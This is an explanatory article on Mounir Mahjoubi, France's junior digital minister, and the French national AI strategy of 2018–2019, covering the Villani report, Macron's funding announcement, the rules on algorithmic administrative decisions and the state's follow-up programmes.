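# Mounir Mahjoubi and France's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy

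## The office, the Villani mission and the report, May 2017 to March 2018

Mounir Mahjoubi is a French entrepreneur and politician who served as Secretary of State for Digital Affairs, the junior minister for digital policy, from May 2017 to March 2019. While he was in office, France drew up a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the report on which it was based, and President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy on 29 March 2018 with about €1.5 billion of funding. Mahjoubi put the government's questions to Villani, answered for AI policy in parliament while Villani prepared the report, and oversaw the directorate responsible for the state's own computing.

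Before joining the government, Mahjoubi chaired the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), an advisory council on digital policy, in 2016. In a Sénat debate on AI on 25 October 2017, he said he had also spent nine years as a network technician on a telephone helpline, where he helped nearly 9,000 people. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2017) contains the full debate.

### What the office could decide

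A secretary of state ranks below a full minister. Mahjoubi's post came directly under the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, which involved him in the digital business of most ministries but gave him sole charge of little. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d’État chargé du numérique* (2017), a committee hearing held on the same day as the Senate debate, shows how much of his work was shared. He was preparing help for small firms with the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, and a digital identity with the interior ministry. He shared responsibility for online piracy with the culture minister, and for the reform of public services with Gérald Darmanin, the minister for public accounts. Mobile coverage depended heavily on an independent regulator.

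Mahjoubi's clearest authority was over DINSIC, the state's central digital directorate, which he told deputies he ran. He had asked it to design a common platform for public services. Citizens would log in once, offices would exchange data in a common language instead of asking people for the same papers again, and people could check what had happened to their data. Even this authority was unsettled. Christine Hennion, a deputy, pointed out that DINSIC belonged to a larger secretariat then being reorganised, and asked what Mahjoubi's own role would be. He replied that the government would announce the new structure very soon.

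Mahjoubi did not control the funding either. When senators pressed him on money for AI, he pointed to the state's existing investment programme and to a €10 billion innovation fund that Le Maire had announced. He expected the fund to free several hundred million euros a year for new technologies of all kinds.

An exchange about the Digital Republic Act shows how the office worked in practice. Parliament had passed the law in October 2016 to open up public data and make online platforms and official algorithms more transparent. A year later, the deputy Laure de La Raudière complained that half of the implementing decrees had still not appeared. Since April 2017, public bodies had been required to publish by default any anonymous document they had already released to an individual, but they were not doing so. She wanted much firmer direction from the Prime Minister's office.

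Mahjoubi answered that he had found the decrees in the file he inherited as a new minister, listed among his predecessor's unfinished work. He said Parliament had voted without fully measuring what the law would cost administrations and companies. His method was to reconvene everyone affected by a decree, identify where they agreed and disagreed, and then publish it. He had done this for three decrees on platforms, which had been published three weeks earlier, signed by the finance minister and the Prime Minister. He promised that the rest would follow one after another and denied wanting to bury them. His account describes his powers fairly accurately, since he could convene the parties, negotiate and push for publication, but others signed the decrees.

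### From France IA to the Villani mission

The new government had earlier work on AI to build on. Under the previous government, a project called France IA had put 17 working groups and some 500 experts to work in January 2017. By March they had produced about sixty proposals and a map of French AI laboratories and companies. That same month, parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices (OPECST) unanimously adopted its own report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017).

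On Friday 8 September 2017, Philippe launched a new AI strategy exercise at the Musée des Arts et Métiers in Paris, with the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, beside him. Accounts of who received the job differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that Philippe had officially entrusted the national strategy to Villani and Mahjoubi together, and that Villani was to hold some 200 hearings. Another article in the same newspaper described Villani as leading a three-month mission "alongside" Mahjoubi. The front matter of the finished report describes the mission as Villani's, assigned by the Prime Minister and running from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. In his foreword, Villani (2018) thanks Mahjoubi for his "plein soutien" (full support) on the initial orientations.

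The two versions are mostly consistent if the strategy and the report are treated separately. Mahjoubi told the Senate that Philippe had charged him with building a national strategy with citizens and parliament. He said he had then put questions to Villani on the government's behalf and asked for answers by December, so that ministers could settle the strategy in January or February. By this account, Mahjoubi was responsible for the government's strategy and Villani for the inquiry. Mahjoubi was describing his own role, but a parliamentary document supports his account of the inquiry. The agenda in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), for a meeting on 7 December, lists a progress report on the mission that the government had given to Villani. The press report of a joint commission was probably right about the political arrangement but imprecise about authorship.

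CNNum, the council that Mahjoubi had chaired the year before, also links the two men, because it supplied most of the mission's team. Four of the six members listed under Villani's name came from the council's staff: its secretary general, Yann Bonnet, and Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin. The other two were Marc Schoenauer, a research director at the national computer science institute INRIA, and Bertrand Rondepierre, a defence procurement engineer. Villani writes that Mahjoubi and expert colleagues helped him assemble the team. This is good evidence that Mahjoubi influenced who did the work and what they looked at first, but it is no evidence that he wrote or approved any particular proposal.

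Several senators doubted that France needed another report. Catherine Morin-Desailly quoted the director of INRIA as saying that France writes reports while other countries invest. Mahjoubi said he shared her impatience with long reports, and that Villani's task was to offer practical directions. Adopting all the earlier recommendations would have cost the state several times its annual budget, so someone now had to choose among them. Pierre Ouzoulias thought Villani's double role ethically questionable, because Villani was a leading member of OPECST, whose own report was barely six months old when the government asked him for another. In his reply, Mahjoubi discussed science teaching and the shortage of women in technology but did not address Villani's double role.

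### What Mahjoubi told parliament in October 2017

Mahjoubi went from the Senate to the Assembly that afternoon and set out four themes to the deputies: the economy, the state's digital services, digital inclusion, and security and sovereignty. He brought up AI only in passing, when he mentioned the debate he had just left, and the difference between the two sessions is a fair indication of AI's place in his work. He linked AI to data standardisation and portability, the ability to move data from one platform to another. He said these questions were not yet on the European Commission's agenda but would be essential to European economies.

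He had explained in the Senate that if manufacturers sold self-driving vehicles that could not exchange data with each other, each customer would be stuck with one supplier for years and the largest company would win. He compared such a market to prisons competing to catch prisoners. He said the state therefore had to set common protocols and keep competition possible. He also sent out what he called an SOS, because France and Europe had too few researchers working on the problem.

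Mahjoubi said the government had deliberately limited Villani's brief on ethics. Villani was to answer some questions but only identify others, so that parliament could put them to the public for debate. These open questions included whether an official should follow an algorithm's recommendation when it might be fairer than a committee, and whether an army should ever use autonomous weapons. Mahjoubi had already told the press that depriving people of this debate would be a denial of democracy.

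His most technical answer concerned deep learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. The Digital Republic Act had opened the code of the algorithms used in administrative decisions. Mahjoubi said this works for a conventional program, because anyone reading the code can see which data go in, what rules apply and what comes out. A deep learning system has no hand-written rules of this kind, so someone who opens it will see little or nothing. He saw the main danger in the data it learned from, which can still be examined. A system trained on the whole of Twitter, for example, would treat the hateful speech over-represented there as reality.

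Mahjoubi offered TransAlgo as a partial remedy. This INRIA project had grown out of work he took part in at CNNum. Its researchers feed data into a system, record the results, repeat this over time and form hypotheses about how the system behaves, without having to examine the program in detail. The approach needs skilled people, though, and Mahjoubi admitted that the state might fail to recruit or keep them.

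Senator Jean-Michel Houllegatte proposed a safety authority with the power to approve AI products before sale, like those for medicines and nuclear power. Mahjoubi said he personally did not believe in a single regulator for all AI. He thought existing authorities, such as those for health, transport and telecommunications, should each learn to deal with AI in their own field. He could see the case for a national ethics institute, an idea from the OPECST report, but said that its role needed defining and that parliament should speak for the public until then.

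Mahjoubi refused to give numbers for the effect on jobs. Forecasts of the share of work that machines would change or replace ranged from 10% to 100%, and he thought none of them certain. He and the labour minister, Muriel Pénicaud, had instead asked France Stratégie, the government's policy-planning body, for scenarios. His concern was whether society could control the pace of the change and train people quickly enough.

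### The report's proposals

Villani finished the report in March 2018, about three months later than Mahjoubi had told the Senate to expect. Its French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on *sens*, which means both "direction" and "meaning". The report has six parts, followed by chapters on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security.

The first part is about data and industry. Villani (2018) argues in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, the official English version, that a few very large companies get most of the benefit from data, and that France would not catch up by trying to build a European Google. He wanted instead to spread the data by treating them as a common good, a resource whose users decide together how to use and govern it. Companies would pool data voluntarily, with the state as a trusted third party between them. The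 authorities could also oblige a private holder to open certain data, case by case, where the public interest was strong enough. A change in European copyright law would let public researchers run automated analysis on texts and databases. Individuals could take their data elsewhere, the portability Mahjoubi had raised in October. Villani also insisted on a firm stance on data transfers outside the European Union.

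State support would go mainly to four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Villani chose them because they serve the general interest, because France and Europe might have an advantage in them, and because none would organise itself without the state. Innovation prizes would set precise goals in each sector. Public and private developers would build tools suited to the sector on shared platforms and test them in "innovation sandboxes". The Mission Villani summary describes a sandbox as a temporary easing of some rules, combined with help in meeting the remaining obligations and the means to experiment in real conditions.

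The proposals closest to Mahjoubi's department concern how the state uses and buys AI. Villani asked for a coordinator working across ministries to carry out the strategy, and for a pool of AI specialists whom any administration could call on. He also wanted simpler public purchasing, with more use of the exceptions already in procurement law and some protection for officials who try unusual contracts.

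The problem Villani described in research was that private and often foreign companies hired researchers away from public laboratories every week. His main answer was a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a proposal that led to the later 3IA institutes. The state would select the institutes through a call for projects and spread them across regions and fields. Each would bring together researchers, students and companies, and a national body would coordinate them. To give them computing power, he proposed a supercomputer for research and a negotiated pass to a commercial cloud service. He also proposed making public posts more attractive by raising pay, especially for people at the start of their careers, and counting years spent in industry towards seniority.

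The part on work starts from much the same uncertainty that Mahjoubi had described to the Senate. Villani proposed a public laboratory to anticipate changes in employment and run experiments, with some measures aimed at the jobs most exposed to automation. He also proposed an index for companies of how well people and machines complement each other, and a review of working conditions by legislators. He wanted to test ways of paying for vocational training that reflect how automation moves value around the economy, and to triple the number of people trained in AI.

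He saw that AI can help save energy but also consumes a good deal of it. A public platform would measure the environmental impact of digital products. The state would support cleaner data centres and European cloud providers that reduced their footprint, and would release ecological data, including some that was privately held.

The fifth part of the report covers ethics. Villani proposed audits of AI systems, evaluation by citizens, and more research on explainability, which means making a system's decisions understandable to people. Engineers would study ethics during their training. A "discrimination impact assessment" would make designers consider early on whether a system might treat some groups unfairly. Effective group actions would let people defend their data rights together, since a single user has little reason to sue. Villani gives predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons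 their own sections, and ends the part by calling for a specific form of governance for AI ethics. The audits have the same purpose as the TransAlgo tests that Mahjoubi had described.

In the last part, on inclusion, Villani set a target of 40% women among students in digital subjects, and backed it with a national database on inequality between women and men at work, more transparent recruitment and promotion, and funds reserved for diversity. He also called for more "digital mediation", the French term for helping people use online services. Mahjoubi had told the deputies in October that 13 million people in France could not use digital tools, and that about a quarter of them would always need a person's help.

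## The announcement of March 2018 and Mahjoubi's defence of it

Villani presented his report on Wednesday 28 March 2018, and that evening Macron gave a dinner for about a dozen AI specialists and company heads. The next day the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris, held a conference called AI for Humanity. Villani and Mahjoubi opened it, and Macron closed it by announcing the national strategy.

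Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, gives the full programme. It is a fair guide to how ministers had divided the subject, with Mahjoubi covering the public's side and his colleagues covering the laboratories and companies. Vidal, the research minister, debated the appeal of public research with Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University. Le Maire, the economy minister, discussed how to produce AI champions with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory. Mahjoubi shared a session on data, the citizen and AI with Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, a computer scientist known for tracing supposedly anonymous medical records back to named people. In the same part of the day, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on biased data and faulty algorithms.

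After the debates, Villani summed up his report in three words: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. The German research minister, Anja Karliczek, and the European commissioner for research, Carlos Moedas, stressed Europe's role before Macron spoke.

### What Macron took from the report

Macron set four priorities: to strengthen research and attract talent, to open up data, to put French and European public money into certain sectors "from health to mobility", and to set the terms of an ethical and political debate.

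Macron adopted the research proposals more fully than the rest of Villani's proposals. Villani had recommended four to six institutes, and Macron announced a network of four or five, with INRIA coordinating the national programme. Villani's report had only hinted at giving INRIA that role. Macron added individual chairs to attract researchers from abroad. According to Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018), he also promised competitive calls modelled on Make Our Planet Great Again, his earlier scheme for bringing scientists to France.

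Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years, but Macron promised only to double the capacity of higher education to train them. Villani also wanted to double the pay of young researchers and engineers, but neither Cassard nor Campus France lists a pay rise among the measures. Macron even presented cost as one of France's attractions, saying "we are cheaper than many others", though he warned that the supply of talent could dry up.

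PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018) reports a wider opening of public data, plans for testing self-driving vehicles and a "health data hub". Villani had proposed a power to make companies open certain data, but Macron said only that he hoped for a European debate on access to large private databases.

Villani had asked for an independent national committee on the ethics of AI, similar to the one France already has for medicine and the life sciences. A week after the speech, the government had not decided whether to create a new body or add a chamber to the existing one. Macron added a proposal for a world panel of experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. He also promised that the state would by default publish the code of every algorithm it used, starting with Parcoursup, the new platform for university admissions.

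The report devoted a whole part each to work, the environment and inclusion, but none of them was among Macron's four priorities. Villani did not treat their omission as a refusal. He told parliament that the announced money covered research, defence and some industrial development, that more might follow for training, and that talks with the labour minister had begun.

### The announced money

Macron put the total at more than €1.5 billion over the five-year presidential term. Nearly €400 million of this, for calls for projects and "disruptive innovation" challenges, would come from the innovation and industry fund, which Mahjoubi had cited when senators asked him about money in October.

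The €500 million of private investment comes on top of the €1.5 billion, although some accounts treat it as part of that sum. AFP's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018) reported that day that Macron's office described the whole €1.5 billion as public funds, which rules out its including private money. The Ministère de l'Économie used the same description three years later in *France 2030* (2021), and Campus France lists the two sums separately.

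OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) records Villani's explanation of the €1.5 billion figure on 5 April, when he presented his report to deputies and senators. He said the France IA project had proposed about the same amount over some ten years, so the government had roughly doubled the proposed annual spending. He had deliberately left costs out of his own report. His team had made many estimates, but the items ranged from research grants to transport policy and were too different to add up. Answering a separate question about energy-hungry chips, he mentioned a state effort of €700 million for hardware, without saying whether it was part of the €1.5 billion.

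### First reactions

In its press release *Annonces du Président de la République sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Syntec Numérique, the digital industry's trade body, welcomed the priority given to AI and its spread through the whole economy, which it had been demanding. In *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, the Toulouse researchers Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018) described both the fears about AI (privacy, opaque decisions, lost jobs, lost sovereignty) and the hopes for medicine, transport and industry, and thought that this mixture called for a clear political position.

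The questions were more pointed at Villani's hearing, where the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel observed that he had built an economic policy around data but offered much less on technology and software. She said AI could not prosper without a strong industry behind it, and asked for a timetable and a cost. Villani replied that researchers everywhere share algorithms, so the fiercest competition is over data and the chance to experiment. He recalled a medical study in which the results depended far more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm. For industry, he suggested an alliance with Germany and Italy on robotics, but he gave no timetable.

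His medical example is a good reason to put data first, but it doesn't fully answer Battistel's point, because a country can hold excellent data and still buy the finished product from someone else.

Announcements by foreign companies that week sharpened that worry. Samsung, Fujitsu and DeepMind were to open AI research centres in France, and IBM was expanding its research there. Google was paying for a chair at the École polytechnique, and Microsoft promised $30 million. During the hearing, a member of the public wrote in to ask whether France could aim to lead while making things easier for American and Asian giants when it had none of its own.

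Villani saw no contradiction, arguing that foreign companies came because France had the talent and that a protectionist policy would throw away that momentum. But he also passed on his fellow researchers' fears that the new laboratories would absorb them unless public research improved, an improvement he called vital. His argument therefore depends on the part of his plan about salaries and working conditions, and the pay proposal was the one Macron had taken up least.

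Claude de Ganay, who co-wrote OPECST's 2017 report, asked for parliament to track the promises, especially the financial ones, and Villani agreed at once.

### Mahjoubi's case: protection as an advantage

Mahjoubi made his case in an interview with the newspaper Les Echos, published on the day of the conference. AFP quoted him as wanting France and Europe to be digital champions "in the service of humanity", and he gave a general rule on data protection as an example. He must have meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which was due to apply from 25 May 2018.

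It was an unusual example for a day devoted to research money and industrial competition, but Macron was saying something similar. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) quotes his interview with Wired, in which he predicted that citizens would want to be sure that nobody used their data against them and to understand the algorithms that affect their lives.

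Mahjoubi developed the argument two weeks later, when he presented the bill that adapted French law to the GDPR. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, séances du jeudi 12 avril 2018* (2018) records him saying that some people found the bill too technical, but that it was highly political, because it carried French and European values and offered people a way to take back control of their digital future. He called it equally important for individual freedoms and for the economy. The timing helped him, because Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had obtained the details of some 87 million Facebook users, and Mark Zuckerberg had just spent two days answering questions in the US Congress. Mahjoubi told deputies that other continents were watching the European model.

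To deal with the American platforms, he wanted the CNIL, the French data protection authority, to have strong powers to punish. He accepted that competition law also needed to adapt to digital markets, but left that for later work with the Assembly, the European Commission and the European Parliament. He asked companies and public bodies to see the new rules as an opportunity rather than one more constraint.

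On 5 April, another member of the public asked Villani whether the new regulation would hinder AI, which needs massive access to data. Villani conceded that there was a tension between strict protection and wide sharing, since the only way to run no risk of a leak is to share nothing. But he said that one person's medical file is worth little to research on its own. The value comes from comparing many files, and people will let researchers do that only if they trust them. He therefore argued that protection has to come first, comparing it to a safety net that makes acrobatics possible.

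This is the best defence of Mahjoubi's position, and it is convincing for medical research. Villani described work at INSERM, the national medical research institute, on linking hospital, general practice, administrative, death and genetic records. Anyone with a legitimate need could have access, with security suited to the case. The GDPR allows for that kind of controlled access.

The argument is weaker in other areas. The regulation ties personal data to the purpose it was collected for, but AI developers often find a use for data only afterwards. The argument also makes an empirical claim, that protection builds trust and trust leads people to share their data. Villani said that people shared health data at very good rates and would stop if trust disappeared, but he gave no figures.

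Bruno Bonnell, a deputy and specialist in the field, complained in February that websites trick people into consenting by showing a large button to accept and a faint line of text to refuse. Consent obtained this way is not a sign of trust. He wanted the law to forbid such designs. Paula Forteza, the deputy in charge of the bill, answered that the law should stay neutral about technology and that the CNIL would deal with the details through codes of good practice. The Assembly rejected Bonnell's amendments and adopted a reference to the GDPR's definition of consent.

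In April, Éric Bothorel described a well-known shopping platform that could legally store customers' bank details from their first purchase without asking, because its head office was in Luxembourg and the authority there allowed it. French shopping sites could not do the same. Strict data protection helps European companies compete only if every national authority enforces it in the same way, and by Bothorel's account they did not.

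### Decisions by algorithm

The same bill also changed what French public bodies could do with algorithms. Nicole Belloubet, the justice minister, handled most of the first reading in the Assembly, but when deputies reached algorithms on 7 February, she left the answer to Mahjoubi. He explained that the services under his authority had to put the rules into practice (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mercredi 7 février 2018*, 2018).

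The Digital Republic Act of 2016 had already created several duties for administrations that use an algorithm to decide an individual case, such as a benefit or a school place:

- They must publish the rules that define their main algorithms, an obligation that Mahjoubi said would apply from October 2018.
- Each decision must carry a visible notice that an algorithm played a part, with a reminder of the person's rights.
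- Anyone who asks must receive an explanation of their own case. It covers how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations carried out.
- The source code counts as an administrative document, so people can request it and rerun a case.

Marietta Karamanli, a deputy of the Nouvelle Gauche group, wanted administrations to send the individual explanation to everyone automatically. Mahjoubi objected that officials could answer such requests only by hand, so they could not do it for every decision. He relied on civil society and advanced users to use the right. He admitted that the full code would interest only very expert people, including Forteza and his former self, but said they could test a system and report to everyone else.

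Karamanli replied that most people affected would never ask, because they did not know about algorithms or did not understand them. The Assembly rejected her amendment by 58 votes to 13. Later research favours her side. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, an empirical study by Pellissier and Wagener, concludes that the right to this information is ineffective.

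Mahjoubi also told deputies that algorithms do what people tell them to do, not what they want, and that the state took responsibility for them. The first claim is right for conventional programs, but it is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Senate in October about deep learning systems, whose rules nobody writes.

French law had barred decisions with legal effects that rested solely on an automated profile of a person. The bill would make an exception, letting an algorithm alone take individual administrative decisions. Ugo Bernalicis, of La France insoumise, feared the spread of profiling and cited COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending no better than people with little or no legal training. Forteza accepted the use of algorithms but objected to secrecy and the lack of any check by citizens. She had already tightened the text in committee with *Amendement n° CL237*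 (Forteza, 2018), which required the authority in charge to keep control of the system and its changes, so that it could explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had applied the system to them.

The Senate wanted much tighter limits on the use of algorithms, and this was one of the disputes that remained when the joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree in early April. When Mahjoubi presented the bill again on 12 April, he asked for a balance between guarantees for citizens and the administrations' need to use efficient modern techniques.

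Forteza quoted Macron's promise to publish the code of Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform, and said she shared the commitment. But the promise concerned the national platform, and three weeks before he made it, a law of 8 March 2018 had given special treatment to universities' own methods of ranking applicants. A university had only to give rejected candidates its criteria and reasons if they asked. The students' union UNEF challenged this arrangement. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it had used an algorithm, according to the court's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020).

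Senators had referred the 2018 bill itself to the same court on 16 May. They argued that an administration which let an algorithm decide alone would give up its duty to judge individual cases. With self-learning algorithms, which can revise their own rules, it would not even know which rules it had applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the exception because of its safeguards. The administration must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, the system's main characteristics. It may not let the algorithm decide alone if disclosing those characteristics would breach a protected secret, or if the system uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The person concerned can appeal to the administration, which must then reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. They can also go to court, where the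 judge can demand the system's characteristics.

The court derived a firm limit on self-learning systems from the duty that Forteza had written into the bill. An administration cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the authority in charge. The ruling still allows machine learning in government. An official may consult such a system before deciding, and an authority could train a model, check it and then freeze it. The authority would still have to explain each decision in detail to the person concerned, which, by Mahjoubi's own account of deep learning, would be very hard.

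## Data, public services and an international panel, April 2018 to March 2019

On 14 June 2018, two days after the Conseil constitutionnel ruled on when the state may let an algorithm make decisions, the government invited its departments to try AI. Mahjoubi backed this call and made another in September, asking companies to pool their data. In the same months he had a smaller part in the national health data service, the research plan and the international panel of experts, all led mainly by others.

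### AI in public services

Mahjoubi initiated the June call, according to *Expérimentation de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration* (2018), a press invitation from the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances. His own directorate, DINSIC, ran the call with the DITP, the directorate that handles public service reform. The state's investment programme funded it.

Any national public service could propose a problem for AI to solve. The winners would get ten months of help. Technical experts would build a prototype with them, while other advisers worked out how it would change officials' jobs. The organisers would then judge from user tests whether the prototype was worth deploying.

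DINSIC's *Le gouvernement lance l’expérimentation de l’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration* (2018) set out five criteria: the expected benefits, technical merit, the team, access to the necessary data, and attention to ethical risks. By November, when DINSIC's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt « intelligence artificielle »* (2018) described the jury's work, ethics had become part of the criterion on technical feasibility, with the qualification "le cas échéant" (where applicable). The twelve jurors did include a member of the CNIL's staff, Félicien Vallet.

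Public bodies sent in 52 proposals. The jury heard 13 of them on 17 October, and Mahjoubi announced six winners on 21 November:

- ACOSS, the agency that collects social security contributions, wanted a voice assistant to answer simple questions from the small associations that use its payroll service.
- Toulouse University Hospital wanted to turn long medical records into standard summaries, for meetings where specialists discuss treatment after lung cancer surgery.
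- The state's land and sea office in the Hérault, where the equivalent of ten full-time staff watch over 6,400 square kilometres, wanted to spot illegal buildings and dumps in aerial and satellite images.
- The nuclear safety authority wanted to search 20,000 letters written after its inspections for early signs of trouble.
- The French biodiversity agency wanted to predict where environmental inspectors would find breaches.
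- The food directorate of the agriculture ministry wanted to use online customer reviews to choose which restaurants and food shops to inspect.

Four of the six projects would help inspectors decide where or what to check. An official would still inspect and draw the conclusions, so these projects raised few problems under the court's ruling. But choosing whom to inspect also affects people, and the restaurant project had the weakness Mahjoubi had described to the Senate when he warned about learning from Twitter. DINSIC's *L'intelligence artificielle pour améliorer les services publics* describes a system that would recognise negative reviews and estimate the probability of a health risk. Rivals can write false reviews, and customers see the dining room but not the cold store. The biodiversity agency's model would presumably learn from past inspections, which show breaches only where inspectors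 went.

DINSIC listed two challenges for each project, such as extracting usable data or helping staff adopt the tool, and none was an ethical risk. Mahjoubi's published statements on the call, in June and November, were about better performance and freeing officials for their main work. When DINSIC opened a second call, it noted that the first call's winners were to have working prototypes in October 2019. Mahjoubi had left office by then.

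### The Lab IA

Six projects received ten months of help, but most applicants received none. In October 2018 ministers decided to create a permanent team, the Lab IA, inside DINSIC. The Comité interministériel de la transformation publique's *L’intelligence artificielle (IA) au service de la transformation publique* describes a service open to all public administrations, with data scientists, shared tools and a network of public researchers. The lab was similar to the pool of specialists that Villani had proposed. The decision named no head, but DINSIC ran the lab and worked with the DITP on the projects. DINSIC also housed Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator for the AI strategy, a post Villani had also requested.

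The committee thought the state should lead a discussion of the ethics of AI in public services, but the tasks it gave the lab were technical and organisational.

The lab stayed small, with five staff, three of them data scientists, according to *Développer l’utilisation des data-sciences et de l’intelligence artificielle pour une action publique*, a DITP progress review updated in January 2022. They and the DITP had supported 20 projects in 2019 and 2020. They had also published 9,500 questions and answers in French for training and testing question-answering systems, and a method for hiding people's identities in administrative documents. That is respectable output for five people, but a very small team for the whole French state, and Mahjoubi had warned in 2017 that the state might struggle to recruit. The review gives no figure for how many of the 20 projects went into everyday use.

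### Asking companies to pool their data

The call of 18 September 2018 was for companies and public bodies interested in sharing data with one another. The Secrétariat d'État chargé du Numérique's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2018) used the argument from Macron's March speech that a dataset's value, like a network's, grows faster than its size. Macron gave the example of a farm, whose data are worth very little alone but could become valuable in a database covering many farms.

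A farmer who has recorded fertiliser use and harvests for ten years has too little data to separate the effect of the fertiliser from that of the weather. A thousand such farms have ten thousand harvests, on different soils and in different weather, and a model can start to tell the causes apart. Each farm's records are almost useless for this purpose alone, so pooling them creates value that the separate records don't have.

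Data usually bring diminishing returns once there are enough for a model to work, whereas each new user of a telephone network can call all the others, so 10 users make 45 possible pairs and 100 make 4,950. In many statistical problems, the error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Pooling therefore helps most when it gives small firms enough data for a useful model or combines different kinds of information. This is a good argument for helping farms and small manufacturers, but a weaker one for enlarging databases that are already large.

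Companies probably needed the state's help to pool data, even where pooling was profitable, because each risked handing an advantage to a competitor while everyone in the pool shared the benefit. Villani had suggested that the state act as a trusted third party. In his call, Mahjoubi asked which pooling projects would be most useful and what kind of support would suit them, and promised a funded call for projects in early 2019. He said he wanted an open and competitive data economy in every sector. Participation was voluntary, and the call did not adopt Villani's idea of requiring companies to open certain data in the public interest.

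More than 70 replies arrived in the two months before the 16 November deadline. They showed interest but did not commit anyone to sharing data. The government then scheduled the funded call for the end of the first quarter of 2019, as Mahjoubi was leaving office.

### The Health Data Hub

The state needed less persuasion in health because it already ran a national health data system. Macron had announced a hub for this data in March, and the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, led the project. She asked three experts to plan it: Dominique Polton, president of the national health data institute; Marc Cuggia, a professor of medical informatics in Rennes; and Gilles Wainrib, founder of the start-up Owkin. The health ministry gave two different start dates for their work, 12 June in *Agnès Buzyn lance la mission de préfiguration du « Health Data Hub »* (2018) and 16 May in *Agnès Buzyn, ministre des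 Solidarités et de la Santé, annonce la création* (2018).

The experts presented their conclusions to Buzyn on 12 October 2018, with Mahjoubi present. She appointed Jean-Marc Aubert, head of DREES, the health ministry's statistics directorate, to set up the hub. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Un health data hub pour le premier trimestre 2019* reported that Buzyn and Mahjoubi had announced the hub together, and that Mahjoubi's post now came under the economy and finance ministry instead of the Prime Minister. The joint announcement is plausible, but the health ministry's account strongly suggests that Buzyn was in charge.

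The hub was to be a single, secure point of access where researchers, companies and public bodies could apply to use health data. It would also help add clinical data to the national system. The experts recommended transparent access rules that left no room for discretion and applied to public and private applicants alike. One scientific and ethics committee would meet monthly to decide on requests.

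The Health Data Hub's first call for projects opened in late January 2019, while the law creating the hub was still before parliament. DREES's *Les 10 lauréats de l’appel à projet du Health Data Hub* (2020) records 189 proposals for ten places. Mahjoubi's September call had drawn far fewer replies, but the two are hard to compare because he had asked companies to hand over data, while the hub was offering it.

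### The research plan of November 2018

Vidal and Mahjoubi presented the research part of the strategy on 28 November, at the first meeting of a ministerial committee set up to follow it. They signed the preface to the *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2018), but most of the work went to research bodies outside Mahjoubi's department. INRIA, as coordinator, was to report to the committee every year. The aim was to make France the European leader in AI research and keep it among the top five countries worldwide.

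Four candidates for the 3IA institutes were shortlisted. *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* (2018), published by the national research funding agency (ANR), gives the Paris and Toulouse projects an A+ and the Grenoble and Nice projects an A. All four had until the end of January 2019 to send a detailed proposal to an international jury.

The plan would raise the number of AI research chairs from about 20 to 190, with 150 in the institutes and 40 elsewhere. It would also raise the number of AI doctoral students funded each year from 250 to 500. The host laboratory or a company would pay half the cost of the new grants outside the institutes. Young researchers still did not get the general pay rise Villani had wanted for them. The government intended to let public researchers spend half their time on private projects, up from 20%. This might persuade some to keep a public post,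 but their laboratories would lose more of their time.

The national operator GENCI was to install a supercomputer on the Saclay plateau, near Paris, in early 2019. It would perform more than ten million billion operations a second and contain over a thousand graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI. Facebook had promised $3 million to increase the computing capacity available for AI.

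The government's innovation council had also launched two "grands défis" (innovation challenges) in July, each with about €30 million over three years. One aimed to improve medical diagnosis with AI, and the other to make systems that use AI secure, reliable and certifiable. Engineers cannot certify a deep learning system by reading its code, so they need other methods, such as proving that its output stays within safe limits for a given range of inputs, or testing it on data that represent the conditions of use. The certification challenge was the part of the plan closest to Mahjoubi's concerns about opaque systems. In November the government was still appointing the directors of both challenges.

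### Where the research billion was to come from

The ministries advertised "1 milliard d'euros" for research by 2022. The plan's budget table gives the total and the French state's share for each item. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount expected from elsewhere:

| Item | Total (€ million) | French state (€ million) | Other sources (€ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3IA institutes | 300 | 200 | 100 |
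| Attracting and supporting talent | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Cooperation, including with Germany | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Computing | 198 | 115 | 83 |
| Research with companies | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Innovation challenges | 200 | 100 | 100 |
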